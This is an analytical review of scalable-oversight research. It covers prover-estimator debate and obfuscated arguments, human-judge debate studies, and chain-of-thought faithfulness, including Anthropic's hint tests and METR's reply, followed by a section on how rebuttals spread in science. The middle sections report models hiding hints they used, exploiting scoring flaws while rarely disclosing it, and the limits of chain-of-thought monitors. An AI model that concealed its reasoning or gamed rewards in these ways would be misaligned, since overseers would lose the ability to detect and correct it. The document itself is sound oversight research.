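3. The prover picks one subclaim and states whether the estimator's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
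4. That subclaim becomes the new main claim, and the process repeats until a person can judge the claim directly.

The prover gains when the estimator's next estimates, or the human's final judgment, show an error in the direction the prover named, and loses when they show the opposite. The estimator's gains and losses are the reverse of the prover's.

In the 100-step example, the estimator can reply that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. He thus gives every step a 99% chance of being true and the conclusion no chance at all. Suppose the prover picks a step at random and claims that 99% is too low. If the step is true, she gains 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and if it is the false one, she loses 0.99. On average she gets

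0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

The prover can do better only if she knows something about where the error is. The estimator doesn't have to find the error, so an obfuscated argument no longer gives the prover an advantage.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any prover there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth, and that this estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover. The computation the estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so a real debate would have to split the 100 steps over several rounds. The procedure used in the proof needs access to the right answers, so training would have to find the estimator instead.

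Honest provers fare worse under the protocol. If all 100 steps are true and the conclusion depends on every one of them, a dishonest estimator can give the same reply as before. The prover knows the estimator is wrong, but each step she challenges earns her only 0.01, so the estimator faces only a tiny penalty for rejecting a correct answer outright. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest prover only if her argument is stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that the main answer changes must be at most ρ × ε, where a low ρ means a stable argument.

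For the chain of 100 steps, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can be enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong. Now suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two-thirds did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this majority, so ρ is only 4. The difference grows with the depth of the debate, because an honest prover's guaranteed average payoff is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With three levels, the payoff is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and 1/100,000,000 for ρ = 100, which is far too weak a signal to train on.

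If a prover has only unstable arguments for a correct answer, the protocol rejects the answer, which is safe but leaves the question unresolved. The guarantee also requires that the prover know the right answer to every subclaim and that the human judgments at the end not be systematically wrong. Mathematical proofs are a typical example of unstable arguments, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling them separately with proof-checking software.

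This describes the revised version of July 2026. According to a footnote, the definition of stability in an earlier preprint caused an error in its main theorem, and three of the six authors found and corrected the error.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the first version of the paper on the AI Alignment Forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Beth Barnes, co-author of the 2020 post, praised the technical work but commented that it did not solve her original examples. She had always seen the problem as telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a protocol can easily be safe if it rejects anything that might be obfuscated. She also found the paper's title "a bit misleading" and expected it to change. The 2026 revision has the same title, although its abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem.

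In the same comments, Barnes was less sure of her result than people who had only heard about it might expect. She thought it plausible that her recipe would not work for arbitrary claims. She also thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have used the wrong tactics, and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed and hoped for more experiments with people. Researchers have since trained language models on the protocol, using multiple-choice questions about long texts. They reported a failure that they did not attribute to insufficient scale alone.

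### Studies with human judges

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) addressed the separate question of whether debates help people judge more accurately. It used questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Hired writers argued for the correct answer and for a tempting wrong one, using quotations from the story. Judges then had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the arguments as well. On one group of questions, about half of the total, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone and 73.3% with the quotations, but adding the arguments did not raise it further (71.7%).

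Parrish and colleagues did not consider this strong evidence against debate in general. The writers had made their cases independently, and the researchers thought debate might need several turns so that each side could point out weaknesses in the other's case.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested that idea the same year in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), where professional writers added a counterargument to each argument. Sixteen judges, chosen because they had done well in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain. They answered correctly 72.2% of the time with arguments and counterarguments, and 74.8% of the time with only the story and quotations. When the researchers rewarded abstaining more strongly, the figures were 64.7% with the debate and 66.7% without it. Neither difference was statistically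 significant. The abstract concludes that for reading-comprehension questions "debate is not a helpful format", but the paper leaves open whether it might help with other tasks, such as highly technical ones.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions from the same dataset, but its setup was much closer to the 2018 game. The judges never saw the story. Two people who could read it argued over several rounds and could reveal short quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. Twelve of the 19 participants were members of New York University's debate team.

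For comparison, other sessions used a single "consultant", who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate did no better than consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 might not yet be skilled enough at arguing or deceiving for debate to make a difference. They also acknowledged that the comparison was not perfectly controlled, because they added consultancy partway through the study.

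| Study | Compared with | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn (about half of the questions) | Story and quotations, no arguments | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns (weaker reward for abstaining) | Story and quotations, no arguments | 72.2% | 74.8% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | One expert, wrong half of the time | 84% | 74% |

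These results contradict one another less than the titles suggest. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help someone who can already look at the story and the relevant quotations. Michael and colleagues studied whether a second expert helps someone who must rely entirely on experts. Before a debate, their judges almost always thought the two answers were about equally likely, so even with the unreliable consultant they did much better than guessing. The later setting is more relevant to supervising an AI system that knows more than its supervisor, but debate's success there doesn't show that the earlier measurements were wrong.

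Later studies used language models as debaters and often as judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two from 2024, *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* by Khan and colleagues and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* by Kenton and colleagues, among the "positive signs" that debate improves judgments on standard datasets. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate as the debaters became stronger. In some of its experiments, each model spoke only once, so a debate looked just like two separate consultancies. The judges still did better with models trained to win debates, which suggests that the training itself made the arguments more informative.

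None of this answers the objection from 2020. In Michael and colleagues' study, both debaters could read the whole story, and a well-chosen quotation could often expose a false claim. An obfuscated argument works only when neither debater can find the false step, and a story of about 6,000 words leaves little room to hide one. Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of the errors in consultancies to experts "obfuscating" evidence, but they meant that the expert had kept the relevant evidence from the judge, not that nobody could find it. Irving commented in 2025 that experiments since the original work had been too underpowered to detect the problem. The two negative studies of 2022 do not support the 2020 objection either, because their arguments were at most 500 characters long in the first round and had no deep chain of steps.

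### Did researchers treat debate as refuted?

The 2020 post includes a dated list of later posts that link to it. In January 2021, the title of an Alignment Newsletter issue called complex and subtly incorrect arguments "an obstacle to debate", which is a fair summary. "Why I'm excited about Debate" appeared nine days later. The list also includes a November 2023 progress report on debate at Anthropic.

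The New York University group behind the two negative human studies also kept working on debate. Samuel Bowman worked on both of them and on the positive study by Michael and colleagues. The team began piloting the positive study in autumn 2022, around the time the second negative paper appeared. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, an undated talk, Bowman described debate between AI systems with a human moderator as his group's main agenda in this area, and credited Barnes among others for the ideas behind it. Unlike people in a cascade, these researchers responded to negative results by changing the design and running another test.

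The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute later based one of its research agendas on *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving. The post version of the paper announces a plan to "dramatically scale up" research on debate and treats the 2020 objection as work to be done, listing a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things still missing. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025), published a month earlier, calls debate the best-known protocol for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

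There is some evidence of scepticism, but little of it involves the 2020 post. In an undated discussion titled *Scalable oversight*, a commenter called it "fairly clearly false" that debate could be the basis of a solution to alignment, arguing that it does nothing about inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system really pursues the goal that its training rewarded. The closest link to the post is one reader's question about a different method, iterated distillation and amplification, which also breaks hard questions into easier ones. The reader asked in the post's comments whether obfuscated arguments were the main reason that interest in this method had "seemingly declined a lot" over three years.

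There is therefore no good evidence that researchers agreed debate had been refuted, and little evidence even that they paid it less attention. But people who quietly dropped debate after hearing about the post would not appear in this record. The continued work also doesn't show that enthusiasm was widespread, because much of it involved the same few people. Irving, for example, co-wrote the original proposal, both of the later protocols and the UK plan, and had more reason than most to persist.

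Work on debate has continued in 2026. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) is another theoretical paper co-written by Brown-Cohen and Irving, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) came out of a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute. Two other papers have titles that suggest opposite conclusions: *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). Either title could easily become a verdict on debate as a whole if people repeat it without mentioning the tasks and judges it applies to.

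Barnes and Christiano's narrower conclusion has held up. Nobody has shown how to use debate to verify a long argument that a single hidden error would ruin. The prover-estimator protocol avoids accepting flawed arguments of this kind only by rejecting the correct ones too. It is still unclear how many important questions depend on such arguments.

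## Unfaithful chains of thought, and a reply that came quickly

Debate relies on a second AI system to expose the first one's mistakes. A simpler form of oversight is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Researchers first asked models for this because it improved their answers to hard questions, and developers now train "reasoning models" to produce a lot of it. A person or an automated monitor can search the text for signs that a model plans to cheat or do harm, and block the response that follows.

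Reading a model's chain of thought helps only if the text is reasonably faithful to how the model reached its answer. Experiments since 2023 have shown that chains of thought often leave out something that influenced the answer, and some people concluded that reading them is pointless. The best-known of these experiments drew a detailed reply within about four months.

### Hints that models do not mention

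In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added cues to their prompts that favoured a particular answer, such as worked examples in which the correct option was always the same letter. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts that the cues shifted the models' answers significantly, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. Researchers can run this test without understanding a model's inner workings, because they know which cue they added and can see that the answer changed. If the reasoning never mentions the cue, it leaves out at least one thing that affected the answer.

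Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, they gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without six kinds of hint. In some, a user or "a Stanford professor" suggested an option, or a symbol marked the right answer in earlier examples. A more suspicious hint said the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, then gave the answer. If a model switched to the hinted option, the researchers inferred that it had used the hint and had another model check whether the chain of thought mentioned it.

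Two news reports, The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* and VentureBeat's *Don't believe reasoning models' chains of thought, says Anthropic*, add separate figures for the more worrying hints:

| Share of cases in which the model mentioned the hint it used | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| All hints | 25% | 39% |
| Potentially harmful hints | 20% | 29% |
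| Unauthorised access only | 41% | 19% |

Both models mentioned hints more often than the same companies' earlier models that do not reason at length. They did so less often on harder questions than on easier ones. Further training raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on the other. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models for exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The models learned to exploit it, but mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

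Chen and colleagues concluded that reading chains of thought can reveal common problems but is too unreliable to be the only safeguard, especially on tasks that need little reasoning. Their task needed little, since a model could repeat the option in the hint.

### What a rate of 25% measures

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each, first without a hint and then with a hint towards an option it had not chosen. The second time, it switches to the hinted option on 200 questions and to one of the other two options on 100. The hint appears in the chain of thought for 50 of the 200 questions, so the disclosure rate is 25%.

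Some of those 200 switches may be due to chance. Since 100 switches went to the two unhinted options, chance probably accounts for about 50 switches per option, which leaves 150 that the hint caused. If all 50 mentions came from those 150, the rate is 33%. Anthropic's researchers corrected for guessing, but they assumed that a guess is equally likely to land on any option. A model that has already ruled out two options will mostly alternate between the others. Even without hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 16 of its 52 wrong answers on the second attempt when the evaluation organisation METR ran it twice on 198 questions.

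The rate excludes the 700 questions on which the answer stayed the same, although the hint may have affected the reasoning there too. It also does not measure whether the rest of each chain of thought is accurate. One of the 150 chains without a mention might correctly show how the model ruled out two options, then give weak grounds for choosing the hinted one. It would count as unfaithful, just like a chain that was entirely invented. A disclosure rate of 25% therefore does not mean that 75% of the reasoning is false.

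The result also depends on how researchers decide whether the text mentions a hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) compared three ways of classifying the text, from a simple pattern search to a language model acting as judge. Young argued that a single figure, such as the 39% for DeepSeek-R1, is not an objective property of a model.

### From "omits a hint" to "hides its reasoning"

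Anthropic found that reasoning models often fail to mention a simple hint they have followed. VentureBeat's headline turned this into general advice not to believe chains of thought. Computing's *AI models are hiding their reasoning on purpose* added a motive, but the test can show only that a model left out the hint, not why. Techzine's *Transparency in AI reasoning process falls short*, which drew on a report in Ars Technica, described a model giving "made-up explanations" in 75% of cases. TechRepublic's *Which Two AI Models Are 'Unfaithful' at Least 25% of the Time* apparently confused the rate of disclosure with the rate of omission, which was 75% for one model and 61% for the other.

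The Decoder noted that Claude's chains of thought averaged 2,064 tokens when they omitted the hint and 1,439 when they mentioned it, and took this as a sign that models put considerable effort into misleading justifications. A simpler explanation is that models write more about harder questions, and they also mentioned hints less often on those questions.

A long LessWrong post, *AI CoT Reasoning Is Often Unfaithful*, was more careful about motives, saying that the omissions usually weren't "something sinister". But it concluded that monitoring chains of thought "won't work when it counts". A commenter objected that a model can use such an easy hint without writing anything down, but that working out how to deceive its developers would take many steps, which the model would probably have to write out.

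Scepticism about chains of thought was already common before Anthropic's paper. In 2024, the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* described a "casual, generalized skepticism" in research discussions, although its author allowed that the position might be imaginary. The essay argued that researchers judged chains of thought more harshly than sparse autoencoders (SAEs). If changing an SAE feature has less effect than expected because later parts of the model compensate, researchers treat this as a nuisance and carry on.

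The negative verdict had not spread across the whole field, and many other researchers trusted chains of thought too much. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) was responding to that excessive trust, although its title sounds like a verdict on the whole method. It estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret a model. The share was higher in medical AI, at 16 of 42 papers.

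### METR's reply

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, replied on 8 August 2025 with *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. Its summary accepts that we can't take everything in a chain of thought at face value, but says that people often go on to conclude that chains of thought are "useless" for monitoring.

METR proposed treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad instead of a report. A model gains little from writing down a step it can do at once, but it does better on a long problem if it records intermediate results. Many of the behaviours that worry overseers, such as planning sabotage, seem complicated enough to need the scratchpad. If so, what a model leaves out on easy tasks is weak evidence of what it would leave out on harder ones.

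To test this, METR first repeated an earlier version of Anthropic's experiment on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got the same results, within the margin of error. It then varied how hard the clues were to understand. The team collected 199 difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which make lucky guesses unlikely, and used only those that a model had failed in ten attempts. One of the 131 clues they wrote was an email exchange revealing that the answer was four more than the solution to a brainteaser, in which a donkey bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and leaves 8. To use it, a model has to calculate 8 + 3 + 4 = 15.

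METR measured the difficulty of each clue by making the model answer without any written reasoning. A clue counted as trivial if the model gave the clue's answer at least 99% of the time, and as requiring a chain of thought if it did so no more than 1% of the time. The three original Anthropic clues that METR tested this way were trivial for every model.

The team then used two definitions of faithfulness. The strict one required a chain of thought to acknowledge the clue, while the relaxed one also accepted a chain of thought that showed all the main steps of working out the clue. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then add 7 to get 23. This fails the strict test, because the model misreports where the numbers came from, but passes the relaxed one.

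The models were not reliably faithful by the strict definition, even on difficult clues, but METR found only three possible failures by the relaxed definition in 21,272 attempts where the clue required a chain of thought. As in the dispute over attention weights, part of the disagreement is about what an explanation should provide. The relaxed definition suits an overseer who wants to notice suspicious reasoning, but a user who wants an honest account of how the model reached an answer still needs the strict one.

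METR also gave OpenAI's o3 model a problem and another model's reasoning and answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the other model had used one. The o3 model caught 99.3% of the cases with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those without. Even for trivial clues, which models often failed to acknowledge, it caught 99% on average.

These figures would be less impressive if the behaviour were rare. If 100 out of 100,000 responses used a clue, the detector would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 3,800 responses that did not, so only about one flag in 39 would be correct. METR acknowledged that its error rates might be too high for some uses.

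The experiment was also artificial. Claude often ignored the clues, so METR used a prompt that told models to use them. A model following instructions has less reason to keep quiet about a clue than one that has come across a leaked answer. The problems with clues were also harder than those without, and the detector may have picked up on that difference. METR wrote that it had not designed the experiments to establish whether chains of thought support confident conclusions in real use. The results are good evidence against the claim that an unfaithful chain of thought is uninformative, but weaker evidence that monitoring would catch a model planning something harmful on its own initiative.

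### Accepting the result but not the verdict

A month before METR's reply, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) had set out a similar position. The paper had more than 40 authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. It cited Turpin's and Anthropic's results as evidence that chains of thought are incomplete, but argued that a monitor doesn't need a complete record to be useful.

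Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons why harmful reasoning might show up in the chain of thought. The first is that a model sometimes has to write its reasoning down. In a transformer, information moves from earlier layers to later ones as the model produces each token, and it can get back to the earlier layers only through the tokens already written. A long series of steps, each depending on the last, must therefore pass through the chain of thought at some point. The second reason is that models tend to reason in writing even when they don't have to, although this habit is less dependable. The usual faithfulness tests don't separate the two reasons and mostly involve simple questions. If a model can follow a hint immediately, the test measures only the habit.

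The paper warned that even on hard tasks, the harmful part of the reasoning might not appear in the text, and that a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence that a model is safe. It also called the opportunity to monitor reasoning "fragile", because developers could lose it by training models to write reasoning that looks good or by adopting designs that reason without words. It recommended that developers measure how well people can monitor each model, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to release the model.

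Several people from the earlier cases signed the paper, including Barnes and Irving, who had worked on debate; Nanda, who had helped write the DeepMind post; and Hendrycks, who had used that post to criticise mechanistic interpretability. Barnes also works at METR, so the two replies were not entirely independent.

A prominent reply can still reach people as more bad news. In 2026, IBTimes UK's *AI's 'Thinking' Text Is Hiding the Real Reasoning 75% of the Time* presented the position paper mainly as a warning that models conceal their reasoning. It cited METR's reproduction of Anthropic's findings as independent support for these concerns but left out METR's conclusion. It also claimed that models disclose less when the truth is more troubling, and illustrated this with Claude's 41% disclosure rate for unauthorised access, although that is higher than Claude's overall rate of 25%.

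### Incomplete or unfaithful?

In a later reply, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) questioned whether the hint test measures faithfulness at all. They argued that any short explanation of a large computation must leave things out, so a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint may only be incomplete. They ran the usual test on three small models, and it classified at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful in every setting.

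They then applied other tests to the chains that had failed. In one, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had contributed to it. It changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings and in 60% in one. In another, they trained the model to forget individual reasoning steps and checked whether its answer changed. At least half of the chains they could test from one Llama model contained a step that affected the answer. Both tests show that the text can affect the answer, but not that it describes the hint's influence correctly.

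Zaman and Srivastava also generated many chains of thought for each question, expecting that a hint left out for brevity would eventually appear. When the hint came from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it reached almost 90% for one model. For hints in metadata or visual marks, extra attempts made little difference. Even if each chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance for 16 chains would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%, so an overseer who read only one chain would usually miss the hint.

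### Why the reply came quickly

METR replied to Anthropic in about four months, similar to the first reply to AxBench and much faster than the second, which took 16 months. The reply was slow if we count from Turpin and colleagues' paper, which was by then more than two years old. None of the sources tests the several possible explanations for the quick response to Anthropic.

The best-supported explanation for the quick reply is that people were already monitoring chains of thought. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring chains of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Organisations that depend on a method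 have a reason to check a negative result about it, but METR said only that it wanted to explore and respond to earlier work.

The prominence of those involved may also have helped. Anthropic's name drew press coverage to the original result, and Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed the position paper. But prominence would explain the attention better than it would explain how quickly the reply came. Google DeepMind was running similar experiments at the same time as METR, so several teams had probably taken an interest before anyone published a reply.

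New tests are also fairly cheap, since a basic hint test needs only prompts and access to the model's reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava used an openly available model as their judge to avoid paying for a commercial one. Finally, Anthropic's researchers pointed out that their result might depend on tasks that need little reasoning, which gave others an obvious hypothesis to test.

### The question in 2026

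More recent hint tests have given very different figures. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced one of 12 openly available reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought but not in its final answer, and in 11.8% it did so in neither. Counting the cases where both mentioned it, about 88% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, compared with Anthropic's 25% and 39%. This makes it hard to treat the 2025 rates as typical of reasoning models. It doesn't show that models have become more faithful, because the models and hints were different, and Young's work suggests that the method of classification could matter as well.

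The original test may also be losing its value. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 said the model used clues much less often than its predecessors, which made the existing tests less informative. A LessWrong post, *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, disagrees.

METR's argument about difficulty depends on how much a model can do without writing anything down. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that leading models such as GPT-5.5 can answer questions that take a person about three minutes, with 50% reliability and no chain of thought. That length has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Three minutes is short for planning a complicated deception, but if the trend continues, the length will reach about 12 minutes in two years, which is enough for more kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI reported in its *Safety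 overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, but said that preserving monitorability remained a core goal.

Anthropic correctly found that models often leave out of their chains of thought simple hints that change their answers. The broader verdict, that chains of thought reveal nothing useful, was wrong about the models METR tested in 2025. That verdict could become more accurate as models change, so old experiments, whatever their results, cannot settle the question for new models.

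## Why replies and later positive results reach fewer people

METR answered Anthropic's paper within months, but a news report later cited METR's work as support for the original finding and left out METR's conclusion. A reply can be prompt and correct and still reach fewer people than the result it disputes. There are several likely causes. People stop testing a method once they think it has failed, and authors keep citing the original paper. Prominent accounts publicise only some papers. Replies are also harder to repeat accurately, and researchers gain little by writing them. The best evidence from machine learning concerns publicity. Most of the other evidence comes from psychology, medicine and ecology, so applying it to AI research is an inference.

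### People stop testing what they think has failed

A mistaken belief that a method fails lasts longer than a mistaken belief that it works, because people who think a method fails stop using it and don't find out they were wrong. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the "hot stove effect", after the cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. They suggested that anyone who learns by repeating what succeeded will gather too little evidence about everything else. This could explain why people and organisations often seem averse to risk and change, which is usually attributed to a dislike of uncertainty.

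Suppose a method succeeds on 60% of tasks. Each of 100 laboratories tries it on one task, and tries a second task only if the first attempt succeeded. On average, the results are:

| What happened | Laboratories | Success rate the laboratory observed |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, no second test | 40 | 0% |
| Success, then failure | 24 | 50% |
| Two successes | 36 | 100% |

The average of the laboratories' estimates is

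0.40 × 0 + 0.24 × 0.5 + 0.36 × 1 = 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%.

Every laboratory reported its results honestly, but the average estimate is 12 points too low. Of the 60 laboratories that began with a success, 24 lowered their estimate after a second test. Of the 40 that began with a failure, 24 would have raised theirs, but none ran a second test. If each laboratory that began with a success had kept testing until its first failure, the average estimate would have been even lower, at about 39%.

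The 100 laboratories ran 160 tests, of which 96 (exactly 60%) succeeded, so the tests themselves are not biased. The error comes from giving each laboratory's opinion equal weight when the disappointed ones have run fewer tests. A newcomer who asks around will therefore get a more negative answer than one who collects everybody's data.

The bias also depends on which laboratories try a second task. If laboratories did so only after a failure, the average estimate would be 72%. Researchers who have spent years on a method may well do this, which would make their optimism as unreliable as other people's pessimism.

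The effect appears even when people don't abandon a method completely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extended the theory to people who only choose an option less often when they think it is worse. If laboratories in the example try one more task after a failure and three more after a success, the average estimate is 54%, which is closer to the truth but still too low.

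Retesting is uncommon even for famous results. Of the 89 highly cited studies examined in *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*, only 24 had an eligible replication, meaning a later study that repeated the original closely enough to check it. The hot stove effect predicts that researchers retest failures less often than successes, but these figures don't show whether they do. For AI research, there is no good measurement of how often researchers retest results or whether they retest failures less often. The five cases in the previous sections are a poor guide because people kept testing all of those methods, and a method that everybody dropped without argument would have left no dispute to describe.

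### Authors keep citing the original

In 2011, Jeannette Banobi, Trevor Branch and Ray Hilborn published a study of seven well-known fisheries papers that other researchers had rebutted. F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011) reports that the seven papers had received 2,982 citations, or about 426 each, while their 24 rebuttals had received 323, or about 13 each. The originals had had more time to collect citations, but they still averaged 17 times more per year. Authors who had found a rebuttal tended to be neutral about the original instead of rejecting it, and 8% of the papers that cited a rebuttal claimed it supported the original.

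The sample was small and unusual. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is something fishy going on* (2011) pointed out that all seven originals had appeared in *Nature* or *Science*. Few rebuttals could match that publicity, however good they were. Hilborn had also written several rebuttals in this field, so he was not a neutral observer.

A paper can cite an article without endorsing its disputed claim. *Citation patterns of a controversial and high-impact paper* (Branch, 2013) examined 664 papers that cited a 2006 article known for projecting the collapse of all marine fisheries by 2048. Only 11% mentioned the projection, so the article's citation count greatly exaggerates how many papers relied on that claim.

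In 2009, Greenberg traced how a claim changed as it passed through a citation network and concluded that citation can give a claim unwarranted authority. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, a review of lung surgery for bowel cancer that has spread, quotes his three mechanisms: authors neglect papers that weaken the claim, repeat it in papers that contain no new data about it, and turn a hypothesis into a fact by citing it as one. Fiorentino and colleagues applied Greenberg's method to 51 follow-up studies of the surgery. Supporters of the operation cited one another heavily, while an article that questioned its effectiveness received only two citations in the network.

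*Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (2025) followed much larger networks, with 764 documents for a claim about food and 2,926 for one about water. The researchers traced each chain to its last document and checked whether it gave a source, or even made the claim. Studies like these show how a claim can spread without evidence, but they can't show how often this happens, because they tend to start from claims someone already suspects. Something similar happened on a small scale with attention weights, when a later survey changed "frequently uncorrelated" to "cannot be correlated".

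The largest body of evidence concerns failed replications. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) compared citations to 80 papers whose experiments had been repeated by three replication projects. The papers came from leading psychology and economics journals and from *Nature* and *Science*. Those that failed to replicate averaged 153 more citations than those that succeeded, or about 16 more per year. The gap existed before the replications and did not narrow significantly afterwards. Of the later papers they read that cited the failed studies, only 12% acknowledged the failure.

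The 12% figure is better supported than the citation gap. The gap was largest for papers in *Nature* and *Science*, and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledged that it may disappear if all the psychology replications are analysed separately. *Revised: Are studies that replicate cited more?* (2019), an analysis on Ruben Arslan's website, had already found this, with a difference of less than half a per cent in one model. It also found no significant difference in how often researchers cited their own studies, although they must have known whether their work had replicated.

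In a later post on his blog, *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman agreed with a reader, Carol Ting, that the study was wrong to classify papers as replicable or nonreplicable by whether a single replication reached statistical significance. The replications also usually tested only one of several results in each paper.

Two other studies measured how a paper's citations changed after it failed to replicate. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) compared papers that failed to replicate with papers that replicated successfully. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) looked only at papers that failed to replicate and compared each paper's citations before and after the failure.

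| Study | Papers | Effect of a failed replication on citations | Later papers that took notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy | 80 | No significant change in the existing gap | 12% acknowledged the failure |
| Von Hippel | 98 | 5–9% fewer, not statistically significant | Under 3% cited the replication |
| Clark and colleagues | 228 | 14% fewer | Not measured |

Clark and colleagues had the largest sample, and their design avoids comparing papers that may have differed from the start. They estimated that citations fell from about 24 a year to 21, and that the drop grew over time. They could not rule out other causes, such as general criticism of older psychology. If their estimate is right, failed replications reduce the original paper's influence, but most of it lasts for years. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* examined four prominent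 cases in which large, multi-laboratory replications contradicted earlier findings. Even in these cases, Clark and colleagues describe only small declines in favourable citations and small increases in unfavourable ones.

A reply to a negative AI paper resembles a failed replication in that it arrives later and contradicts a result people have already absorbed. These figures suggest that the negative paper will lose little of its standing in the first few years, although nobody has repeated the analysis on AI papers.

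### Prominent accounts publicise some papers and not others

The large machine-learning conferences accept thousands of papers, and many researchers rely on social media to choose which ones to read. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues studied two accounts on X, run by AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, that regularly share new papers with a large audience (*Position: AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process*, 2024). They matched each shared paper with an unshared one from the same venue and year, on a similar topic and with similarly prominent authors. Papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their matches. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12.

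Half of the posts appeared within a day of the paper's release and 95% within a week, so the papers' citations can't have caused the sharing. But people who choose papers for a living may be good at spotting those that will do well. To check this, Weissburg and colleagues compared conference reviewers' scores for shared and unshared papers. The scores were similar, but they were available for only 939 of 7,222 pairs.

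The researchers also tried to adjust for paper quality. Before this adjustment, sharing raised a paper's chance of being in the more-cited half by 19 percentage points and in the top tenth by 9 points. They then subtracted the shared papers' advantage in review scores. For instance, if shared papers were also 5 points more likely to score above the median, the 19 points would become 14. The adjusted effects were smaller, but all remained statistically significant.

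The subtraction is only valid if the hidden qualities that attract citations raise review scores to the same extent. Weissburg and colleagues list "hype" among those qualities, but reviewers may not reward hype, in which case the adjustment would not remove its effect. A random sample of their matched pairs suggests that this is a problem. One pair matches "Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models", on a question that interests lawyers and journalists as well as researchers, with a paper on how much data augmentation is worth. The memorization paper would probably have drawn more citations even if neither account had mentioned it.

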